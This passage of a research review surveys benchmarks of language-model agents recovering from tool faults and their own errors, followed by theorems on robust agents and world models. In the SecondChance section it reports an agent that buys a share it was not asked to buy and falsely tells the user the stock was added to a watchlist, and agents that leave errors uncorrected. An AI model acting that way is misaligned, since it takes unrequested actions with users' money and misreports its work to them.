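Agents cope best with temporary faults that come with an error message. With the warning, the nine models recovered from 81% of these faults on average. They recovered from 38% of permanent faults with an error message, 28% of temporary faults without one, and 18% of permanent faults without one.

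A second call would have fixed an implicit transient fault as easily as an explicit one, so the difference between 81% and 28% arises mainly because the agents did not notice the implicit faults. They often trusted the wrong answer and passed it to the next tool. Zhu and colleagues made the wrong answers detectable by common sense, and an error such as a day-old price would be harder to catch.

After explicit permanent faults, the agents noticed the problem but often failed to find a way around it, and some kept calling the broken tool. Their success depended heavily on the response required. Without the warning, DeepSeek-V4-Pro succeeded in only 5% of these tasks at the first level, where it should have stopped, 68% at the second, where a direct substitute was available, and 38% at the third, where it had to switch to another series of tools.

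None of the nine models stopped correctly in more than 9% of those first-level tasks. The standard prompt may partly explain this, because it told agents to complete every part of the task and did not mention stopping. With the other prompt, which did mention stopping, MiniMax-M2.7 and the three Qwen models still succeeded in only 12% to 27% of these tasks.

### Finding another route

Wang, Hager and colleagues (2025), in *Hell or High Water*, tested whether agents find another solution when the first is blocked. They turned database queries into 4,450 functions and wrote 830 questions. Each question has at least two solutions that share no functions, one using a single function and another combining several. The agent has to find functions with a search tool. When it tries a suitable one, the program disables that function and prompts the agent to try a different one, but always leaves another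 solution available.

| Model | Correct without failures (%) | Correct with failures (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 71.4 | 41.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 64.1 | 35.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 38.9 |
| GPT-4o | 60.5 | 38.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 42.3 | 23.3 |

Agents received a message describing exactly what had happened, so these losses don't come from undetected faults. In 53% to 66% of the failed runs, a function the agent needed never appeared in its search results. In another 12% to 26%, it appeared but the agent never used it. When the researchers supplied just three functions and no search tool, Qwen 2.5 lost only a little accuracy after a failure. The main difficulty in this test was therefore finding an alternative among thousands of functions.

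Wang and colleagues also gave agents only functions that could not solve the problem. Llama 3.3 was more likely to give up before it ran out of turns, while Qwen 2.5 generally kept trying. Giving up early saves time on impossible tasks, but the agent also loses some tasks it could have solved.

### When the reliable tool changes

A tool can also stop working partway through a session. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) adapts a psychological test in which people sort cards by a rule that changes without warning. In this version, an agent schedules meetings over 90 turns using three groups of tools that do the same thing. Only one group works at any time, and the others return a bare failure message.

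The first group works for 15 turns, then the second takes over. After turn 40, copies of the same session continue in three ways: the second group keeps working, the first starts working again, or the third works for the first time. Each session with a change branches again after turn 65. The agent is not told when a change happens. The table shows the percentage of turns after turn 40 in which the agent completed its task, averaged over 16 runs.

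| Model | No change | Back to the first group | New group |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98 | 100 | 87 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94 | 75 | 66 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 100 | 99 | 60 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 80 | 74 | 39 |

An agent could solve this problem by using one group until it fails and then trying another. With three groups, each change would cause at most two failed calls. DeepSeek-V4-Pro instead tended to choose one group early in the session and stay with it, whether or not it worked. GPT-5.5 usually called the working group along with one or both of the others. This kept its completion rate high, but after the working group changed, only about a quarter of its calls went to tools that worked.

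These routines resemble the habits of agents trained in mazes, but they form without further training. The network doesn't change during a session, so an early choice can affect later ones only through the session's history. That history also contains the failure messages, which should have prompted the agent to switch.

Each model's score is the share of its calls that go to the working group, multiplied across the changes in a session. When Ye added the simple rule to the instructions, GPT-5.5's score rose from 0.14 to 0.86 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's from 0.38 to 0.74, but MiMo-V2.5's rose only from 0.13 to 0.15 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's from 0.25 to 0.32.

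The tools' descriptions also mattered. In another test, GPT-5.5 had five groups of cloud-storage tools. It called all five groups in each turn when the descriptions presented them as parts of one service, but about one per turn when the descriptions presented them as rival providers.

### Workflows that allow for failures

If designers know how often each tool fails, they can work out in advance what an agent should do. In *ResiliBench*, Ao, Min and colleagues (2026) did this for 5,040 tasks with unreliable tools, spanning 30 software services in six categories. They modelled the tasks as Markov decision processes, in which each action has possible outcomes with known probabilities, and derived workflows with the highest expected success rate. The language model receives the workflow in its prompt and still has to carry it out.

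On average, widely used language models succeeded in 62.1% of tasks with the best workflow, 54.3% with deliberately flawed workflows, and 50.8% with only a prompt to reason step by step. The best workflow's lead of 11 percentage points over step-by-step prompting suggests that agents don't find the best response to unreliable tools by themselves. But the remaining failures aren't all the agents' fault, since a tool may fail so often that no policy could finish the task. The averages also don't separate agents that gave up too soon from agents that kept retrying.

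### Interrupted tasks

An interruption can erase an agent's history while leaving its environment unchanged. *ContinuityBench* tests this with three existing sets of tasks, which involve customer service, everyday apps and the command line. The researchers stop the agent at a set point, then resume the task from the environment's current state. The resumed agent starts with no earlier context, with a structured summary, or with that summary and a full list of past actions.

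Interruption reduced the average success rate of GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash from 41.7% to 28.0%. The interruption doesn't change the true state, so a policy based on that state would perform just as well afterward. These agents have to reconstruct the state, and in trying to, some lost track of the conversation, some spent their effort on recovery but made little progress, and some followed the extra context too closely.

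The summary alone did better than the summary with the full list in 11 of 18 comparisons. This is weak evidence that less context is better, because a fair coin would land heads at least 11 times in 18 about 24% of the time. Still, the result suggests that a complete record does not reliably solve the problem.

In *Handoff Debt* (2026), one coding agent takes over from another. The title refers to the extra work the successor has to do because it receives too little information. A strong successor may finish the task without any notes, but only after working out what its predecessor had done.

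Agents can also lose track of a task when nobody restarts them. In *Joi-Bench-Task* (2026), users interrupted five voice agents that were reporting results and had explicit instructions to resume after an interruption. Every agent answered when the user asked a question, but the agents then went back to their report in only 49% of cases, compared with 74% after a pause.

### Newer and stronger models

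Stronger models complete more tasks, but their success rates don't consistently drop less when something fails. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest success rate in ToolMaze without faults. Across the four faults, without the warning, its success rate averaged 21.9%, compared with 31.2% for GPT-5.5 and 31.1% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

Among six openly available models, Zhu and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in parameters was associated with a gain of about 17.9 percentage points in ordinary success and 4.9 in recovery from faults. Six models are too few to establish a trend with confidence, and these came from several developers and differed in more than size. But Wang and colleagues saw a similar pattern within two model families, where larger versions were usually more accurate yet lost about as much accuracy as smaller ones when functions became unavailable.

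The more capable models seem better at following advice about failures. The warning in ToolMaze raised average success under faults by about 20 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 12 for GPT-5.5 and only 3 for MiniMax-M2.7. In Ye's test, the rule also helped the two most capable models and did little for the others. The more capable models can apparently recover from more failures than they do with an ordinary prompt.

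Newer models may also be better at replacing a tool when an alternative is easy to find. GPT-4o lost over a third of its accuracy in *Hell or High Water*. In second-level ToolMaze tasks with an explicit permanent fault, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score fell only from 74% to 68%, although Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell from 81% to 55%. The two tests are too different to show how much models have improved. None of these experiments tested an OpenAI model newer than GPT-5.5.

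### A proposed law of recovery

A formula that predicted how well an agent recovers would save a great deal of testing. Vuddanti and Chittiprolu (2026), in *Recoverability Has a Law*, claim to have found one. They define an agent's expected recovery regret as

ERR = L(agent's policy) − L(best possible recovery policy),

where L is the average loss in a run. A step adds 1 to the loss if it ends in an unresolved tool failure, plus up to 0.5 for the tokens it uses. Each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. The proposed law estimates the regret from the success rate RR and the cost C, which is scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

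ERR ≈ 10 × (1 − ES), where ES = RR / (1 + 0.5C).

Vuddanti and Chittiprolu tested four open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters on four sets of tool-use tasks. They report that the predictions were within 5% of the observed regret.

This accuracy is impossible for at least some of the policies. Nobody knows the best possible recovery policy, so the researchers substitute the best one they tested for each model and set of tasks. That policy's observed regret is therefore zero by definition. But if it succeeds in 80% of runs at a cost of 0.2, its ES is about 0.73 and the formula predicts a regret of 2.7. The prediction is correct only if the policy succeeds in every run at no cost. Vuddanti and Chittiprolu acknowledge that their reference policy is not the true optimum, but this doesn't remove the contradiction.

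The formula also doesn't account for when failures happen. If an agent always fails, but only at the tenth and last step, its success rate is zero and its predicted regret is 10. But the failure adds only 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39 to its loss. Even with the highest possible token cost at every step, the total loss would be about 3.6, and the regret can't exceed that.

The mathematical argument is weaker than the word "law" suggests. It gives an approximate upper limit on regret, which serves as a prediction in the experiments. The theorem that ES is the only suitable measure of its kind relies on a definition of "suitable" that already requires a linear relationship with regret. The derivation also assumes that fault probabilities stay constant, so it would not apply to Ye's test, where which tools work changes during the session.

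## Language-model agents and recovery from their own errors

A language-model agent can make mistakes even when every tool works. It may misread a number, change the wrong customer's phone line or stop before the task is finished. On a long task it will probably make some error, so its success depends largely on how many errors it repairs.

Suppose an agent makes an error on 1% of its steps, and any error it doesn't repair ruins the task. If it repairs none, its chance of completing a 100-step task is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If it repairs 80% of its errors, only 0.2% of its steps ruin the task, and the chance rises to 0.998¹⁰⁰, or about 82%.

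*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gives a general formula for how many steps an agent can complete if it repairs none of its errors. An agent that gets each step right with probability p can complete about ln(s) / ln(p) steps with probability s. At p = 0.99, it has an even chance of completing 69 steps. Repairing 80% of its errors would raise p to 0.998 and the number of steps to 346, and repairing 90% would raise the number to 693. Making fewer errors would have the same effect if it raised p by the same amount.

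The formula shows how small gains per step can add up to rapid progress on long tasks. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, reported in 2025 that the length of software tasks that leading models complete with a 50% success rate was doubling about every seven months. Sinha and colleagues point out that ever smaller gains in accuracy per step would be enough for such growth. It could also come from models getting better at repairing their own errors.

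The example assumes that repairs take no time and that one error doesn't make the next more likely, though for many models it does.

### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues gave language models a dictionary that assigns a whole number to each of several five-letter words. In each turn, the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge. All but the two smallest models got the first turn right almost every time, but even for the best of them, Qwen3-32B, the share of runs without an error fell below half within 15 turns.

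Accuracy also declined from turn to turn, even though the researchers counted a turn as correct whenever the model added the new number properly to its own, possibly wrong, total. To find out why, they replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones that contained a chosen share of errors. With no errors in the history, accuracy was still lower at turn 100 than at turn 1, so the length of the text alone reduced accuracy somewhat. The more errors the history contained, the further accuracy fell. The researchers call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning, and suggest that it comes from training models to predict the likely continuation of a text, since a text full of mistakes probably continues with more. Larger models were no less susceptible.

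Self-conditioning matters for an agent that repairs an error and carries on, because the record of the error stays in its history. It can't lower the chance of a flawless run, because the history contains no errors until the first one occurs. Suppose that in the 100-step example the error rate triples to 3% after the first error. If the agent still repairs 80% of its errors, its chance of success drops from 82% to 73%.

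Thinking models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, were largely unaffected. They could also handle far more steps in a single turn. GPT-5 managed over 2,100 and Claude 4 Sonnet 432, while DeepSeek-V3 failed at four when it had to answer directly. But a running total is easy to correct because the model can add up the numbers again, whereas an agent that has bought the wrong share has to reverse the purchase.

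### Errors that return a success message

Many of an agent's own errors produce no failure message. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) gives the example of a phone company's agent that turns on roaming for the wrong line. The tool reports success because it did what the agent asked.

In another of their cases, a user asks an agent to add a company's stock to a watchlist. The agent has no watchlist function at that point, so it orders one share and tells the user that the stock is on the list. The order tool runs without an error. The tool's reply and the agent's message both suggest that nothing went wrong, and both remain in the history that the agent uses for every later step.

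An error message shows the agent that something went wrong and which call was responsible. A failed call also usually leaves the records unchanged, so trying again is often enough. After an error that produces no message, the agent has to suspect a problem, find the action that caused it, work out what that action changed, and reverse the change without damaging anything else.

Most tests of recovery inject errors into an otherwise sound run. Dokme and colleagues object that such errors are usually visible as a failure or a missing confirmation. The well-formed wrong answers in ToolMaze are an exception, but they came from the tools rather than the agent.

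### Telling an agent about an error

If agents fail to repair silent errors only because they don't notice them, a simple warning should help a great deal. SecondChance tests this with errors that agents made on their own. Ten openly available models attempted 487 tasks in three existing test environments: customer service with a simulated user (τ²-bench), a series of scripted requests (BFCL) and a set of personal apps (AppWorld). The researchers chose 129 errors from these attempts and saved the history and the environment's state just after each one, so each saved point contains one known error that still needs repair.

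Twelve models then continued from the saved points with one of four levels of help:

1. Nothing beyond the ordinary history.
2. A sentence stating that an earlier action was a mistake.
3. The same sentence with the exact action that was wrong.
4. A repair plan, which explains what the action changed and, where the researchers had found one, gives a verified way to undo it.

To recover completely, the agent must correct the error, leave other protected data intact and finish the task. If there is a user, the agent must also tell them about the error, follow the company's rules and make no false claims. The table shows the percentage of runs in which the agent corrected the error, followed by the percentage in which it recovered completely.

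| Model | No help | Notice | Location | Repair plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-sol | 21 / 16 | 21 / 15 | 27 / 16 | 43 / 27 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 3 / 3 | 4 / 4 | 3 / 3 | 16 / 12 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 2 / 1 | 5 / 4 | 2 / 2 | 12 / 9 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 19 / 5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 14 / 3 |
| All 12 models | 2 / 2 | 2 / 2 | 2 / 2 | 11 / 5 |

The two OpenAI models did not run in AppWorld, where scores were lowest, so the comparison somewhat flatters them.

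Telling most models that they had made a mistake, or where it was, made almost no difference. They could read the wrong call and its arguments in their history but still did not reverse it, so failure to notice the error can't be the whole explanation. However, the notice didn't include an instruction to fix the mistake. Part of the repair plan's advantage may come from making clear that the agent should fix it.

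GPT-6.1-sol was an exception in customer service, where each level of help raised its rate of complete recovery, from 21% to 24%, 29% and 34%. In BFCL, its complete recoveries out of 37 fell from four to two and then one as it received more information about the error, then rose to seven with a plan. Combining the results from the two environments makes the first two kinds of help appear to have had no effect on this model.

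Correcting an error and finishing the task did not always happen together. With a plan, Llama-3.3-70B corrected 10 of 38 customer-service errors but left the user's request unfulfilled in all ten cases. Of 84 AppWorld runs that passed the task's original test, 40 left the error in place, including some with a duplicate payment.

Some agents admitted an error without correcting it. On customer-service errors with a known fix, gpt-oss-20b with a plan told the user about the error in 61% of its runs but corrected none of the errors. Other agents corrected an error and then undid the correction. This happened in 13 of the 84 BFCL runs with a plan in which the agent corrected the error at some point.

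In a further test on 18 BFCL errors, the researchers' program made the correction itself, added it to the history and let the agent continue. This raised task success by 44 percentage points over the runs without help, so the errors had reduced success, and the agents could often complete the tasks once the errors were corrected. The agents still undid the correction at least once in 20 of 180 runs.

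### Errors that surface many steps later

In SecondChance, the agent takes over immediately after the error. *CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies errors that have had time to spread. Its agents operate a desktop computer with up to 17 applications, such as a bank, an email program and an online shop. The researchers linked short tasks into longer workflows in which each task needs the result of the one before. In one run, the agent counted nine award categories in a document that listed ten, then ordered nine trophies.

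Researchers collected 619 failed runs by six agents and labelled the root cause of each. They defined the root cause as the earliest error that the agent did not undo and without which it could still have completed the task. Wrong clicks and typing errors made up only 19% of root causes. Planning and perception errors, such as using the wrong year's tax return, made up 57%. In most of the remaining runs, the agent stopped too early or ran out of steps.

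The error became visible a median of 17 steps after its root cause. In 60% of the runs where it became visible, the first evidence appeared at the last step. An agent that waits for evidence of an error will often find it too late, so it has to check its work before anything looks wrong.

To test recovery, the researchers replay a failed run up to 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 steps past the root cause, after repairing any unrelated earlier mistakes. The same agent then continues for up to 100 steps without being warned of the error. The table gives the range across the six starting points. An agent counts as noticing the error if the reasoning it writes soon after taking over refers to a problem in the earlier work. A task counts as completed if any of three runs meets every requirement. The last column shows how often each agent completed ordinary tasks from a clean start, also with three tries.

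| Agent | Noticed the error (%) | Completed the task (%) | Clean start (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 16.2–32.3 | 18.9–25.5 | 85.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18.8–44.0 | 0–7.7 | 68.9 |
| Kimi-K3 | 7.8–18.5 | 7.4–23.1 | 66.9 |
| EvoCUA-32B | 21.8–32.7 | 2.3–6.4 | 18.1 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 14.3–25.8 | 0–1.2 | 9.2 |
| OpenCUA-72B | 14.1–26.1 | 0–0.9 | 5.1 |

Noticing an error helped only a little. A program that checks the final result accepted an average, across the six agents, of 15.6% of the runs in which the agent noticed the error and 12.2% of those in which it didn't. Agents often identified a problem but left the affected data unchanged or repaired only some of the consequences.

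The agents keep only the 20 most recent screenshots in their history, so after 25 steps they can no longer see the screen on which the error occurred. Four agents completed at least one task when they took over at 20 steps, and all four completed fewer at 25. GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 noticed a larger share of errors at 25 steps than at 20. Hu and colleagues suggest that an error leaves more traces as it spreads, while its origin becomes harder to reconstruct. However, GPT 5.5 failed so rarely that only 69 of the 2,250 test states come from its own runs. With about a dozen of these at each starting point, such differences may be due to chance.

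The completion figures also depend on how the results are judged. The checking program accepted at least 31% of one agent's single runs, more than the 25.5% that the best agent reached with three tries, so the two measures must apply different standards. The figures in the table come from a language model that reads the record of a run and assesses each requirement. In a comparison on 80 tasks, this model never passed a task that human judges failed, but it failed five of the 20 that they passed.

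### Training on recoveries

CUA-Recovery includes a second set of 377 workflows for training. To create examples of recovery, the researchers let Qwen3.5-35B-A3B continue from an erroneous state with a hint about the error. The first hint identifies the wrong step, and if eight attempts fail, later hints add the conflicting evidence and the affected data. If those attempts fail too, a teacher model gets one try. The researchers keep the first continuation that completes the task and delete the hint, so that the example shows an agent finding and repairing the error by itself.

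As in DAgger, the training data include examples of how to act after an agent's own mistakes. But the runs with mistakes come from several agents, and a program that checks the final result replaces the expert.

The researchers trained one copy of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on 8,577 of these examples and, as a control, another copy on the same amount of text from successful runs of the same workflows. The table shows the results in per cent. The first two columns show recovery from the original model's own failures, averaged over the six starting points. MyPCBench contains the tasks the workflows were built from, and Odysseys consists of unrelated tasks on live websites.

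| Training data | Errors noticed | Tasks completed after an error | MyPCBench, clean start | Odysseys, clean start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.9 | 0.2 | 9.2 | 24.1 |
| Successful runs | 23.6 | 0.3 | 13.8 | 28.4 |
| Recoveries | 35.2 | 1.9 | 24.5 | 34.9 |

Training on recoveries helped agents recover from errors far more than training on successes did. It also improved their performance when they started without errors, probably because they still made some along the way and could now repair some of them. Part of the gain may have come from the teacher model, which supplied some of the recoveries and may have shown better ways to work in general.

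The trained model noticed many more errors and met more of each task's requirements, but it still rarely recovered completely, finishing fewer than 2% of the tasks. It finished none when it took control 20 or more steps after the root cause.

It did better on some other agents' failures. When it took over directly after one of Kimi-K3's errors, it completed 16.6% of the tasks, compared with 11.6% for Kimi-K3 itself. Kimi-K3 is much the stronger agent from a clean start. One reason may be that an agent tends to repeat its own mistakes. An agent that misread a screen may well misread it again when checking.

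### Going back to an earlier state

An agent that notices an error soon enough could return to the last good state and continue from there. Bang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Recovery*, tested this ability with a method called RETRACE. For them, recovery means restoring an earlier state, and the test has four steps:

1. An agent completes a computer task. The researchers replay its actions three times and keep the run only if the actions succeed every time.
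2. They stop a replay partway through and let a model deliberately do something wrong, for one step in most tests and up to five in others.
3. The agent has up to ten steps to put things right.
4. The researchers replay the rest of the original actions. If these still complete the task, and the screen looked the same as before the disturbance, the agent has restored the state.

The replay in the last step detects changes that can be invisible on the screen, such as a changed settings file, because a fixed sequence of actions will probably fail if anything it depends on is different.

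When the agents carried on with their task, they hardly ever restored the earlier state. EvoCUA-32B did so in fewer than 1% of cases on average. When the researchers asked the agents to go back and showed them the target state, the rate rose by an average of about 18 percentage points. Bang and colleagues conclude that the agents have the ability but ordinary tasks do not bring it out. General models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained the most, and models with extensive extra training on computer tasks gained less. This training may consist almost entirely of runs in which the agent never returns to an earlier state.

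The low rate without a request is weak evidence about whether agents recover in the sense of reaching the goal. An agent that notices a wrong font and selects the right one has solved the problem without restoring anything. It would still fail this test if the replayed actions then went wrong, which they might, because they were made for one particular state.

Returning to an earlier state can help an agent recover from an error, if the return succeeds. The researchers took tasks that EvoCUA-32B had failed and restored an earlier state for it by replaying its actions up to that point. With one or two further tries, the agent succeeded more often from a state partway through the run than from the beginning. The difference shrank as the number of tries increased to five.

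When agents had to restore the state themselves, the benefit was small or negative. Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate on whole tasks rose from 70.3% to 71.8%, and Qwen3.5-9B's rose from 38.8% to 41.6%. EvoCUA-32B's fell from 54.9% to 51.6%, and UI-TARS-1.5-7B's fell from 17.3% to 15.7%. Each figure is an average of only two rounds of tests, and most of the differences are no larger than the variation between rounds. The records of failed runs show how a bad restoration can do harm. One agent tried to restore a state in which a menu was open, then acted as if the menu were open when it was not.

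In a separate comparison, Qwen3.5-9B gained 4.9 points when its instructions for going back to a target state included the history up to that state, but only 1.1 points when they also included the history of the error. The difference would fit with self-conditioning, but the uncertainty is again large.

### Taking over a failed run

Results from Recovery-Bench also suggest that agents can perform worse when they see a record of earlier errors. Letta, a company that develops agents with long-term memory, had the weak model gpt-4o-mini attempt tasks in Terminal-Bench, where agents type commands into a computer's terminal. Other models then took over the failed runs. According to Letta's *Introducing Recovery-Bench* (2025), these models solved 11.2% of the tasks on average, compared with 26.3% in the ordinary test. They did best when they received only the altered computer, worse when they also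 received a summary of the earlier actions, and worst when they received the full list of actions. The results of ContinuityBench weakly support the same conclusion. Letta has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it sells tools for managing what an agent keeps in its history.

The models also ranked differently in recovery than in the ordinary test. Claude 4 Sonnet came first in the ordinary test with 34.8% but third in recovery, while GPT-5 scored only 20.2% in the ordinary test but came first in recovery. The conference abstract *Recovery-Bench* concludes that coping with a polluted history is a separate ability from solving tasks. Five models are too few to show how closely the two abilities are related, and these models are now more than a year old.

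Part of the drop from 26.3% to 11.2% may be due to harder tasks rather than errors in the history, because a test made of failed runs contains more hard tasks than the original. Suppose half of all tasks are easy and half are hard, and every model solves 80% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. From a clean start, each model scores 45%. Among the tasks that one model failed, about 82% are hard, so another model starting from scratch would score only 23%. Its score would halve even though it inherited no errors, and the measured drop of 57% isn't much larger. The comparison between the three kinds of history is better evidence of the effect of errors, because it uses the same failed runs.

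### Whether agents are unable to recover

The same selection effect weakens the evidence from CUA-Recovery that language-model agents cannot recover from their errors, because every test state comes from a workflow that the agent had already failed. The clean-start scores also come from easier tasks, since a typical workflow combines three of the original tasks. If Kimi-K3 had an independent 66.9% chance of completing each task, it would complete all three only 30% of the time, even with no earlier error to recover from. Its score of 7% to 23% after an error is therefore a smaller drop than the table suggests. A fairer comparison would start the agent from the beginning of the same workflows, with the same number of tries.

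Some errors in SecondChance were impossible to fix. For example, the agent can cancel the order for one share but can't remove it from the records. The researchers proved that 15 of the 129 errors have no fix, demonstrated a fix for 57, and could not determine whether the other 57 can be fixed. All 15 unfixable errors are among the 75 that GPT-6.1-sol faced, so even a perfect agent could not have scored more than 80% on them. On the 37 of these 75 errors that have a known fix, GPT-6.1-sol recovered completely in 32% of runs without a plan and 54% with one. Excluding the unfixable errors changes little for most of the other models. Six of the 12 recovered completely from fewer than 10% of the fixable errors even with a plan.

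Fixable errors can also become unfixable. In 30 BFCL runs that the researchers followed state by state, nine errors were beyond repair as soon as the agent made them, while 14 could still be fixed at the end of the run. The agent would have had to check before acting to prevent those nine, since better recovery would not have helped.

Newer models do better. GPT-5.5 and GPT-6.1-sol each tried to recover from each fixable error three times at each level of help. The table shows the percentage of complete recoveries for each model.

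| Environment and model | No help | Notice | Location | Repair plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service, GPT-5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 39 |
| Customer service, GPT-6.1-sol | 37 | 50 | 59 | 81 |
| BFCL, GPT-5.5 | 4 | 0 | 5 | 23 |
| BFCL, GPT-6.1-sol | 16 | 11 | 5 | 37 |

All 18 customer-service errors are from telecom tasks, and in 17 of them the agent changed the wrong thing, such as the wrong phone line. So the improvement may not extend to other kinds of error. But on these errors, an agent that learned only where it had gone wrong recovered completely more than half the time.

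The results also depend on how recovery is defined. In the customer-service runs without help, GPT-5.5 reached the goal, as defined by the task's original test, in 36 of 54 cases and GPT-6.1-sol in 50. But GPT-5.5 never corrected the error, so a customer may have got what they asked for while roaming stayed on for someone else's phone.

Both benchmarks leave out most of the strongest models of late 2026. The newest models in CUA-Recovery are GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. SecondChance includes GPT-6.1-sol but no other model of its generation, and no models from Anthropic or Google's Gemini series. It also ran GPT-6.1-sol and the gpt-oss models at low reasoning effort, and GPT-5.4-mini and Qwen3-32B with reasoning turned off. Since written reasoning largely removed self-conditioning in the running-total task, these settings may well have lowered the scores.

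In SecondChance, agents mostly have to recover from errors made by other models, and GPT-6.1-sol faced only errors made by openly available models. It might not make those errors itself, and it may have more trouble detecting the errors it does make.

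## Whether broad recovery requires a model of the world

An agent that recovers from a few kinds of mistake may have memorised a response to each. If it copes with a great many unexpected situations, memorisation is a less plausible explanation, and the agent may have learned how its environment works. Researchers at Google DeepMind have proved two theorems that support this idea under certain conditions.

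The term "world model" has several uses. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) covers models that predict observations, models that predict a more abstract internal description, and language models as implicit world models. In the two theorems, it means a set of probabilities, either for how causes produce effects or for how actions lead to new states.

### Adapting to a changed environment

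*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) describes the environment as a causal Bayesian network, which is a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects, plus the probability of each variable's values given its direct causes. The agent observes some of the variables and makes a decision. Its reward U depends on the decision and the environment.

The environment then changes. A local intervention alters one variable in a way that doesn't depend on the others, for example by fixing its value. A mixture of interventions, written σ, applies one of several, each with a known probability. The agent knows which σ applies but can't practise under it. The theorem assumes that for every σ, the agent's policy π_σ earns an average reward within δ of the best possible policy π\*_σ:

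E[U | π_σ] ≥ E[U | π\*_σ] − δ.

Anyone who can observe the agent's decisions under all these changes can then reconstruct the part of the network that affects the reward, directly or indirectly. Each reconstructed probability is off by at most γ(δ), which is zero when δ = 0 and grows linearly for small δ. When δ is above zero, the reconstruction may miss weak causal links. The theorem holds for almost all environments. The exceptions are finely balanced environments, such as one where a variable changes how much the reward fluctuates but never its average.

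Suppose an agent earns a point for correctly guessing whether a floor is wet. A leaking pipe makes the floor wet with probability p, and an observer wants to find p. The observer tells the agent that the pipe is leaking and that someone will dry the floor with probability q. The floor is then wet with probability (1 − q)p, so the best guess changes from "wet" to "dry" when this falls below one half. If the agent's guess changes at q = 0.375, then p = 0.5 / 0.625 = 0.8.

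*Summary of robust agents learn causal world model* explains why this should work for the whole network. To keep the reward high, the agent has to account for the variables that directly affect the reward, then the variables that affect those, and so on back through the diagram. Richens and Everitt also proved the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find a good policy for every such change.

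Their theorem covers only agents whose decisions don't affect the environment, such as one that guesses whether a floor is wet, so it doesn't apply to a robot that moves things around. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to agents whose actions change their environment.

### Pursuing many goals in one environment

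In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues keep the environment fixed and vary the goal. A goal may be a sequence of sub-goals, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several sequences. A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

The theorem assumes that for every goal of depth n or less, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The environment has a finite number of states, its probabilities don't change, and the agent can get from any state to any other. For each transition probability P = Pr(s′ | s, a), an observer can then calculate an estimate P̂ from the agent's choices, with

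|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

If P = 0.95 and δ = 0.2, the error is at most 0.034 for goals with 101 sub-goals and 0.0034 for goals with 10,001. Even an agent that fails often must therefore encode accurate probabilities if it meets the condition for long enough goals. By contrast, an agent can provably be optimal for every goal that concerns only the next state without its choices revealing anything about the probabilities.

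### How a choice reveals a probability

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, gives a simpler way to extract the probabilities, using goals with only two alternatives. In the corridor example, suppose the agent can also walk back, and so can try "forward" from the same cell any number of times. The observer doesn't know that "forward" works with probability p = 0.95, and sets the goal that "forward" either works in that cell r times in a row or fails on the next try. The agent must commit to one alternative with its first action, say by stepping left for the successes or right for the failure.

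The alternatives have probabilities p^r and 1 − p, so an optimal agent picks whichever is larger. The observer raises r and watches for the switch:

- At r = 58, the successes have a probability of about 0.0510 and the failure 0.05, so the agent steps left.
- At r = 59, the successes have a probability of about 0.0485, so the agent steps right.

The switch shows that p⁵⁸ ≥ 1 − p ≥ p⁵⁹, so p is between 0.9497 and 0.9504. An agent with δ = 0.2 might switch anywhere from r = 55 to r = 63, but the observer could still estimate p to within 0.01.

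Richens and colleagues tested a similar procedure in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Each of their agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption. The extracted probabilities still had a low average error, which shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. This result is encouraging, but it comes from a very small environment.

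### How broad the competence must be

Recovering from every state is not enough to meet the conditions of either theorem, because an agent can do that for one goal without encoding the transition probabilities. The corridor policy that returns from the side cells eventually reaches the goal from anywhere. It is the best policy whether the chance of a knock is 5% or 50%, so nobody could calculate that chance from its actions.

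The theorems instead require good decisions under every local change, or success at a wide range of goals. The second condition can be relaxed, since the proof uses only a small subset of the goals. Richens and Everitt expect that agents robust to fewer changes would reveal some causal knowledge, though less than the full network.

Adapting to changes also takes more knowledge than pursuing new goals. Suppose a lamp and a buzzer always come on together. An agent can plan for any goal that involves them without knowing whether one causes the other. But if someone disconnects the buzzer, the agent needs to know whether the lamp depends on it.

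The 2025 theorem gives little assurance about rare or irreversible events. It allows the largest error, relative to the probability, when events are rare. For a transition with probability 0.0001 and goals of depth 101, the permitted error is about 0.0014 even when δ = 0, or 14 times the probability. An agent could meet the condition and still treat such an event as impossible. The theorem also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, which excludes dead ends. In the example, the agent has to try "forward" up to 59 times, which would be impossible if the first failure were fatal.

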